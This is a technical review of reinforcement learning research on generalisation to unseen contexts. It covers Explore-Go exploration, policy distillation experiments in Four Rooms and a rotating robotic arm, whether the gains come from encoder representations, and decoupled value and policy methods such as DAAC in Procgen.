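In Four Rooms, the agent turns and moves forward relative to the direction it faces, so rotating the entire grid doesn't change the best action. But a new arrangement of doorways is generally not a rotated copy of an old one.

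The theorem also doesn't directly cover exploration. Its dataset consists of the states on the teacher's own routes, and a larger subgroup normally means more training contexts. To extend the result to more varied states in the same contexts, Weltevrede and colleagues rely on the same evidence from mismatched augmentations as in their work on exploration.

### Rotating the arm

The first experiment keeps the symmetry but uses ordinary networks with three hidden layers. The teacher is a hand-written rule that applies a torque of −2 to the shoulder for 12 steps and 2 after that, and a constant torque to the elbow. The switch in shoulder torque is abrupt, whereas the theorem is meant for smooth behaviour. The arm earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target and small rewards for getting closer. The returns are averages over 20 seeds.

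| Training positions | Students in the ensemble | $\kappa$ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

By symmetry, a perfect policy would earn the same return in the test as in training. With two training positions, the student copies its teacher almost perfectly at those positions but misses the target in most test episodes. With eight, its test return is close to the best possible.

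Larger ensembles also raised the test return, by 0.08 from one to ten students and by 0.12 from ten to a hundred, even though the bound's $1/\sqrt N$ term falls much more over the first increase than the second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only limits the loss, but it means we can't use the formula to predict how much a larger ensemble will improve the return.

### More poses from the same contexts

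Increasing the number of shoulder positions from two to eight adds training contexts, which exploration can't do. A second experiment keeps the number at four and also varies the arm's starting pose. Each training context has one random pose, and the test draws both the shoulder position and the pose at random.

The arm can reach other poses by moving, so trajectories from other poses add reachable states without adding shoulder positions. Weltevrede and colleagues compared three datasets:

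| States for distillation | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories from the four training contexts | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| The same, plus each context's pose at the other three shoulder positions | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| The same four, plus twelve new random poses | 1.14 | 0.49 |

With the first dataset, the student could associate a shoulder position with the one pose it saw there, as an agent on the cross can associate a colour with an arm. The second dataset breaks this association by including exact rotated copies. Random poses gave the same improvement without exact copies, which Weltevrede and colleagues take as a sign that the benefits of augmentation go far beyond learning an exact symmetry.

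But the random poses are also more varied than the exact copies. The second dataset has four different poses relative to the shoulder, and the third has sixteen. Since the test includes new poses, the policy may have learned more about rotation from the copies and more about poses from the random poses, with the same total benefit.

Both larger datasets also contain four times as many trajectories. All students made 500 passes through their data with the same batch size, so those with more data received roughly four times as many updates. The gain was also small, and test returns stayed below half the training return, even though the teacher, a SAC agent, had trained on the full range of contexts and should have supplied good labels everywhere.

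### Distillation in Four Rooms

The Four Rooms experiment is the closer test of exploration, because all its datasets contain 500,000 states. The teachers were 20 PPO agents with Explore-Go, trained on 200 contexts like those of Weltevrede and colleagues. Because these agents also practised away from their usual routes, their labels there should be fairly good. The researchers built three datasets for each teacher:

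- The "Teacher" dataset contains states from the teacher's own episodes, from the original starts.
- The "Explore-Go" dataset contains states from the teacher's episodes after an Explore-Go exploration phase of up to 50 steps.
- The "Mixed" dataset takes half its states from the teacher's episodes and half from pure exploration.

The student learns the teacher's probabilities for the three actions. The choice of loss matters. Czarnecki and colleagues found in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) that subtle differences between distillation methods can change performance drastically. Weltevrede and colleagues fitted the probabilities directly because this worked significantly better than the alternatives. They think it helps that probabilities share a common scale when the students are averaged.

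At test time, the ensemble averages its students' action probabilities and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose three students at an unfamiliar doorway assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.5 to moving forward, and 0.05, 0.6 and 0.05 to turning left. The averages are 0.58 for forward and 0.23 for left, so the ensemble goes through the doorway, whereas the second student alone would have turned left. Correcting one such mistake may turn a failed episode into a success.

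The more varied datasets, Mixed and Explore-Go, led to significantly better test returns than the Teacher dataset. An ensemble of ten students beat a single student on every dataset. All three kinds of ensemble had a training return of 0.92, the same as the teachers, so better performance in the training contexts can't explain the differences.

The teachers' average test return was 0.74. Among the students, a single network scored 0.72, so copying a policy into one new network doesn't guarantee an improvement. An ensemble of ten scored 0.84. The ensemble distilled on the Explore-Go dataset did significantly better than the teachers, but this compares ten networks with one, and the paper doesn't include an ensemble of ten reinforcement learning agents for comparison.

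Such an ensemble would need ten times the training data. The ten students share one dataset. Collecting it took about a million extra environment steps, or roughly 12% of the teacher's training. Each distillation run took about ten minutes, compared with two hours to train a teacher.

These results strengthen the augmentation account. In each comparison between datasets, the students had the same teacher and the same number of states, but those trained on varied states did better in new contexts, even though their value estimates were no more accurate. All students also had fixed targets, so changing targets can't explain the differences between datasets either.

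The students differed in their training settings as well as in the states they saw. To choose the settings, the researchers used the distillation loss on 50 held-out training contexts. They tuned separately for each dataset, which gives each a fair chance. With the chosen settings, students made about 780,000 updates on the Teacher dataset and about 49,000 on the Explore-Go dataset, where the learning rate was ten times as high. The paper calls its test contexts "unseen" but doesn't state whether they were all unreachable.

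### The same states with different labels

The Mixed dataset also makes it possible to compare different training targets on the same states. This comparison was missing from the work on value targets, where extra states always came with wrong targets. Weltevrede and colleagues used the same states for behaviour cloning, in which the student learns the recorded actions instead of the teacher's probabilities. For half of the Mixed dataset, these actions come from a pure exploration policy that never tried to reach the goal.

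Behaviour cloning did considerably worse on the Mixed dataset than on the other two, but the drop was almost entirely in new contexts. In the training contexts, the ensemble of ten still had a return of 0.91, compared with 0.92 on the other datasets, probably because the teacher's actions were common enough along the main routes to outweigh the exploratory ones.

The extra states helped when the teacher labelled them but hurt when the labels were exploratory actions, which supports the view that varied states need reasonable targets. In the Explore-Go ablation, either wrong targets or a smaller share of useful data could explain the lower test return. The distillation result is relevant here because a dataset that was half exploration still beat one made up entirely of the teacher's own states, so exploration data can be useful when the labels are good. However, the two cases differ because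 Explore-Go's buffer was already varied before the exploration data was added. The wrong labels in behaviour cloning are also much cruder than the errors that bootstrapping produces.

Distillation from an ordinary PPO teacher is still untested. If the teacher's labels are good enough in states off its usual routes, an agent could train normally and benefit from varied states afterwards. But if the teacher has learned shortcuts, as on the cross, the extra states may only reinforce them.

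### Other uses of a teacher's labels

Later studies collect extra states in other ways. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), which concerns the control of mobile phone networks, proposes using the trained teacher to label states already in its replay memory. This requires no further interaction, and the dataset is varied if the memory holds data from many radio cells. The teacher has also trained on these states, so its labels for them should be more reliable than its labels for new states.

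In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), students learn to control an air hockey robot. They first learn to copy the teacher from 20,000 of its episodes. Each group of students then plays another 20,000 episodes, and the teacher labels the states they reach. This adds states that a student gets into through its own mistakes, which an exploration policy might never visit. The final students all train on both sets, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra states contribute.

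*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) offers a loose parallel in language models. It finds that distillation improves predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text more easily than on text like the training data. With one small teacher, prediction error rose by 0.3% on familiar text and fell by 1.6% on unfamiliar text. As in Four Rooms, a student can improve in new settings without fitting its training data any better, but the language-model study varies the teachers rather than the states on which the student copies them.

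*Representation Convergence* studies policies that learn from each other during training instead of from an already trained teacher. It reports that learning this way makes the policies less sensitive to irrelevant features of the image, and attributes this to changes in the networks' internal representations.

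## Whether the gain lies in the learned representation

Students that copy the same teacher do better in new contexts when they copy it on more varied states, so training on those states must change something in the network. The two 2023 studies explain this change differently. We can think of a deep network as an encoder followed by a head. The encoder turns an observation into a list of numbers, called features or a representation, and the head turns those numbers into actions or values. Exploration could improve the encoder so that it produces useful features for new states. Or it could leave the encoder mostly unchanged and teach the head what to do in more situations.

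### Two accounts of the same gain

Jiang and colleagues hold that the benefit extends "beyond representation learning". Their evidence is the corner-start grid, where exploration helped an agent that stored its values in a table and had no features. They extend the idea to networks by pointing out that a network can map similar states to similar representations. A state that is unreachable as an image may then have a representation close to that of a reachable state. What the agent has learned about the reachable state also applies to the unreachable one, so the argument for reachable contexts applies here too.

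The effect has been compared to that of DAgger, a method from imitation learning. An agent that copies an expert drifts into states the expert never visited, and its mistakes then compound. DAgger trains the agent on those states so that it learns to recover. An exploring agent gets similar practice at recovering without an expert.

Weltevrede and colleagues had objected to an earlier workshop version of this argument. In the 2023 study, they noted that it seemed to conflict with their frozen-layer experiment, which pointed mainly to better representations. A year later, they cited that experiment as support for the view that the gain is partly an implicit form of representation learning. They repeat the claim for unreachable contexts in the 2026 paper, arguing that an agent trained on more states may learn representations that carry over to states it can't reach.

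The positions are closer than they sound. Jiang and colleagues accept that varied data may improve representations as a side effect, and Weltevrede and colleagues claim only part of the gain for representations. A simple inequality, which neither group uses, shows how both can be right. Let $f$ be the encoder, $u$ an unreachable state and $r$ a reachable one. Suppose the head's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between features. Then

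$$|\hat Q(u,a)-Q^*(u,a)| \;\le\; |\hat Q(r,a)-Q^*(r,a)| \;+\; L\,\lVert f(u)-f(r)\rVert \;+\; |Q^*(r,a)-Q^*(u,a)|$$

The error in the new state is at most the error in the reachable state $r$, plus a term for how differently the encoder $f$ represents the two states, plus the true difference between their values. Jiang and colleagues argue that exploration reduces the error at $r$, while in the augmentation account it changes $f$ so that states calling for the same behaviour are represented more similarly.

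For example, suppose $u$ and $r$ have the same true value, the agent's estimate at $r$ is off by 0.3, and the encoder term is 0.1. The error at $u$ is then at most 0.4. If the agent trains on $r$ until the error there is 0.02, the limit falls to 0.12 with no change in the encoder. But an encoder that placed $u$ close to a state on the agent's usual route, where its values were already accurate, could lower the limit as much without a better estimate at $r$.

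The coloured cross result fits both the augmentation account and the alternative. White differs from magenta in only one colour channel, so a network may well represent the white and magenta northern tips similarly. Ordinary PPO encounters magenta on only one arm, say the southern one, and never learns what to do at the magenta northern tip. PPO with Explore-Go does learn this, and could then act correctly on white even if its features still depended heavily on colour. Its returns on white therefore don't show whether the network stopped using colour.

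### Evidence from inside the networks

The 2026 experiments measured returns, coverage, the variety of states in the buffer and the value error, all of which describe the agent's data or its outputs. Nearly all the evidence on exploration so far is of this kind. The main exception is the frozen-layer experiment of 2023.

That experiment used a linear probe, a standard tool for studying trained networks. Weltevrede and colleagues froze everything up to the first fully connected layer, which outputs 512 features, and trained a single linear layer on top. With three actions, this layer has 1,539 parameters. Since it was trained only on narrow data, it could not have learned what to do off the best routes. The agents that had explored more during training still generalised better, so the advantage must have been in the frozen layers.

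The experiment shows less clearly which of those layers matters. A single linear layer directly on top of the convolutional layers learned nothing, so the researchers also retrained the first fully connected layer. If the convolutional layers preserve the 9×9 size of the input, as their settings imply, that fully connected layer has about 1.3 million weights. To train it, the agents had only their narrow starting data and at most 4,000 fresh steps. They may therefore have failed to recover because they had too little data, rather than because the convolutional features were poor.

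The division between encoder and head also matters. The original network had three more layers after the frozen ones, so counting the first fully connected layer as part of the encoder is a choice. That layer may already compute something close to "turn left here". If so, freezing it preserves part of what Jiang and colleagues would call knowledge about reachable states.

The observations in this experiment make their account more plausible than it would be for a video game. Each observation is a set of 324 zeros and ones, always centred on the agent. Moving one doorway changes only two of these numbers, so an unreachable state can look very similar to a reachable one before the network processes it.

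The researchers didn't examine what the learned features contain, either by trying to read irrelevant information from them or by comparing the features of matching states in different contexts. Suau and colleagues came closer in the maze when they swapped the signal's colour and measured the change in action probabilities, but this tested the network's output, not its features. *Representation Convergence* attributes its gains to changes in internal features, though it varied how the policies learned rather than how much they explored.

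### A proposed test

The 2023 experiment is half of a test that could separate the two accounts. This design for the full test is a proposal, not a published experiment. In Four Rooms, researchers would freeze the encoders of agents that explored a little and agents that explored a lot. They would then train two new heads on each encoder, one with data from the best routes and one with data from all reachable states. The labels would be the exact optimal values, which can be computed in this environment, so inaccurate targets could not affect the results.

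| Frozen encoder | Data for the new head | Expected if the head's knowledge matters most | Expected if the encoder matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little exploration | Best routes | Poor in new contexts | Poor in new contexts |
| Little exploration | All reachable states | Much better | Hardly better |
| Much exploration | Best routes | Hardly better | Much better |
| Much exploration | All reachable states | Good | Good |

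The existing results cover the two rows with data from the best routes, and they favour the view that the gain lies in the encoder, although their labels came from ordinary DQN training. If training the head on all reachable states also greatly improved performance with the encoder trained with little exploration, both accounts would be partly right, and the sizes of the two gains would show how much each contributes. Repeating the test with the network split after each layer in turn would make the conclusion depend less on where the encoder is taken to end.

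The cross would allow a more direct look at the features, because its background colour is irrelevant by design. Let $f(x,c)$ be the features when the agent is in cell $x$ on background $c$. We could compare how far the features move when only the colour changes with how far they move when only the position changes:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert f(x,c)-f(x,c')\rVert \text{ over } x \text{ and } c\neq c'}{\text{average of } \lVert f(x,c)-f(x',c)\rVert \text{ over } c \text{ and } x\neq x'}$$

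A ratio is better than a plain distance because a network can double all its features and halve the weights that follow without changing its behaviour. For the raw images of the four training colours, $\rho$ is about 4.7, and for features that ignore colour it is 0. If the augmentation account is right, $\rho$ should be lower with Explore-Go than with ordinary PPO, and it should stay low when we include white. If Jiang and colleagues are right, $\rho$ need not fall, and success in the white state should depend instead on whether the agent acts correctly in the reachable state with the closest features.

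Researchers could also train a linear classifier to read the colour from the features. The last hidden layer has 32 units and there are only 32 reachable states, so the classifier could probably fit any labelling of them and should be tested on positions it did not train on. Success there would show that the features contain the colour, but not that the head uses it. To test that, researchers would have to change the colour and see whether the action changes.

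### When accurate values require misleading features

The augmentation argument requires correct targets, which for DQN means accurate values. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to think accurate values can harm generalisation. Their example is the Procgen game Ninja, where the goal is always to the right. At the start of two levels, the agent, bombs and platform are in equivalent positions, and only the appearance differs, with a black background in one level and a blue background in the other. Moving right is the best action in both.

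The levels differ in length, however. A PPO agent finishes the black one in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. The only reward is 10 at the goal, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the opening screens are worth about 7.9 and 6.1. The end of the level isn't visible from the start, so the network must recognise the level, for instance by its background, to get both values right. If it ignores the background, its best prediction is about 7 for both, which leaves a squared error of about 0.8. Training pushes the network to remove this error. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter level the higher value.

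This would be harmless if the value function had its own network, but PPO agents that learn from images usually share one encoder between the policy and the value function. The policy can therefore also use features that identify the level. It may come to depend on them and then fail on a new background.

In Ninja, the background predicts the value but not the right action, which is the reverse of what colour does on the best routes of the coloured cross. Exploration can't remove this correlation, because the background and the length of the level are both part of the context. At every point the agent reaches in the black level, the goal is closer than at the same point in the blue one. Training the network to predict values accurately in more of these states further encourages it to recognise the level.

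The value error wouldn't reveal this problem either. It is an average over the training contexts, so a network that has memorised them all can have zero error, as a lookup table would.

### Separating the policy from the values

Raileanu and Fergus report that the obvious remedy, training separate policy and value networks, led to much worse training performance when Cobbe and colleagues tried it in 2020, with no progress on many games. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and a separate policy network loses the good deal that a shared encoder learns from predicting values.

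Their method, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), therefore uses a separate network to learn the values, while the policy network learns only the advantage of each action over the policy's average. Under the best policy, moving right has an advantage of 0 in both Ninja levels. A mistake that costs two steps has an advantage of about −0.16 in the short level and −0.12 in the long one. The values differ by 1.8 between levels, but the advantage of this mistake differs by only 0.04, so telling the levels apart improves the policy network's predictions much less.

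IDAAC adds a second safeguard, a discriminator network that takes the features of two observations from the same episode and predicts which came first. The encoder is trained to keep the discriminator's accuracy at 50%, which removes information about how far along the episode is and therefore how many steps remain.

Jiang and colleagues list scores for both methods on all 16 Procgen games. DAAC has a higher test score than PPO in 14 games, the same score in maze, and a lower one in caveflyer. IDAAC's extra safeguard usually adds little. Training scores help to show where the improvement comes from:

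| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | DAAC, training | DAAC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 22.5 | 20.7 |

Dodgeball and heist fit the argument well, because DAAC did better than PPO on new levels without doing better in training. But in plunder DAAC learned the game far better, and it also had the higher training score in ten other games, so much of its advantage may have little to do with overfitting. Even in ninja, the game that illustrates the argument, the gap between training and test scores grew from 1.4 to 2.0.

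### How far the objection reaches

Moon and colleagues (2022) pursue a related idea in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Weltevrede and colleagues adapted their PPO code for the coloured cross, where the policy and the values had entirely separate networks. Ordinary PPO still failed on white, so features learned for the values can't have caused that failure.

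In Four Rooms, the agent sees the doorways, the goal and itself, so it can work out the exact value without recognising the context, which it can't do in Ninja. But with only 200 arrangements in training, recognition may still be easier. Suppose the best action in two arrangements is a step forward, but the goal is ten actions away in one and twenty in the other. The policy can treat them alike, but to predict their values, 0.91 and 0.83, the network has to measure the whole route or remember it.

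In the DQN experiments, Explore-Go produced more accurate values than TEE or the agent with the stronger bonus, and also did better in new contexts. This suggests that precise values are not the main cause of overfitting. The evidence is only a correlation, since Explore-Go also changed which states the agent trained on.

PPO in Four Rooms shared an encoder between policy and values, so it was exposed to the problem Raileanu and Fergus describe. Rerunning that experiment with separate networks, or with DAAC, would show whether Explore-Go still helps when the policy doesn't depend on features learned for the values. The distillation results suggest that it might, because those students never predicted values and still benefited from varied states. For an agent that learns a policy directly, the augmentation argument may depend more on correct actions than on accurate values.

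DQN can't avoid the problem this way, because it chooses actions directly from its values. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of returns instead of a single number, as QR-DQN does. In Ninja, a network that ignores the background could then predict that returns of 7.9 and 6.1 are equally likely, which is correct for the two opening screens taken together. This should weaken the incentive to recognise the level, though it doesn't remove it, because a network that used the background could still predict the return more precisely. In their Procgen tests, QR-DQN did better than DQN, but improving exploration helped more.

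The objection is most serious for the maze in Doom, where the agent can't see the vest at the start. An accurate value for the first view would require knowing where the vest is, much as in Ninja. Explore-Go improved the test return in the Doom maze, but the experiment didn't measure value error, so we don't know whether more accurate values contributed to the improvement.

### Damage from early training data

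Both accounts assume that the gain comes from the states themselves. *Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl et al., 2021) focuses on the order in which a network sees its data. An agent's early data come from a poor policy, and its early value targets from poor estimates. The features it forms early may persist and harm generalisation, even after the agent has mastered its training contexts. The paper's method, Iterated Relearning, repeatedly transfers the current policy to a fresh network during training, so that each new network starts from better data.

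Explore-Go could help for a similar reason. An ordinary agent wanders early in training and later follows a few good routes, so its data become less varied. Explore-Go keeps the starting states varied throughout training, so its data should change less.

Several results in Four Rooms make this unlikely to be the main explanation. In the 2023 experiment with a million training steps, test scores began to fall in the second half, after exploration had faded out, so the damage came from late, narrow data rather than early, poor data. TEE keeps the same mix of collectors throughout training but did worse than Explore-Go. And if the distillation teachers had carried lasting damage from their early training, a fresh student with fixed targets should have done better than its teacher, but single students did slightly worse. This comparison isn't decisive, because the student also copies the teacher's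 mistakes, and the teachers had trained with Explore-Go.

The comparison between distillation datasets is stronger evidence, because all of those students started from fresh weights and still generalised better when trained on more varied states. Early damage to the weights may also worsen generalisation in ordinary training, but exploration can help without repairing that damage.

### Noise and less training

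Exploration also makes the data noisier, and noise can prevent a network from fitting its training set too closely. This could explain why a few random transitions raised the baseline's test return even though they also increased its value error.

Exploration could regularise training through variety in the states or through errors in the targets. Regularisation through varied inputs is one proposed explanation of why data augmentation works, so it doesn't compete with the augmentation account. Errors in the targets would be an alternative, but the evidence is mostly against this explanation. Test returns fell when exploration steps were added to Explore-Go's buffer, and when distillation students had to copy exploratory actions instead of the teacher's.

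A simpler possibility is that Explore-Go generalises better because it trains less. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that it does better with less training data, and conclude that the benefit comes from the distribution of the data. Their comparison rules out a larger data budget as the cause, but not the smaller number of updates.

### Easier learning from varied starts

An agent that begins some episodes close to the goal finds the reward sooner and may simply learn the environment better. Jiang and colleagues note that attributing the gain to better training performance assumes that the network readily learns features that generalise. Their main argument would hold even for an agent that already had perfect features.

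In their comparison of seven PPO-based algorithms, training and test scores rose together in many games. In those games, each extra point in training came with about one extra point on new levels, and the two scores were almost equal. In the remaining games, higher training scores went with lower test scores, but most of these games were either nearly solved or too hard for all the methods. Jiang and colleagues expect different results for value-based methods such as their own.

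Training scores can also be misleading. The other six algorithms draw all training levels equally often, but prioritised level replay favours those from which the agent seems to have most to learn. In starpilot it scored 2.6 in training and 27.9 on new levels, so its training score is a poor measure of how well it had learned the game.

In Four Rooms, Explore-Go lowered PPO's training return, so a better training score can't explain the better test score. But the training return covers only the original starting states, so the agent could have become better at navigating in general without scoring higher. Testing the trained agents from every reachable state would show whether this had happened. The 2024 study did count the states in which each agent acted optimally. TEE acted optimally in more of them than Explore-Go but still did worse in new contexts, so broader competence in the training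 contexts can't be the whole explanation either.
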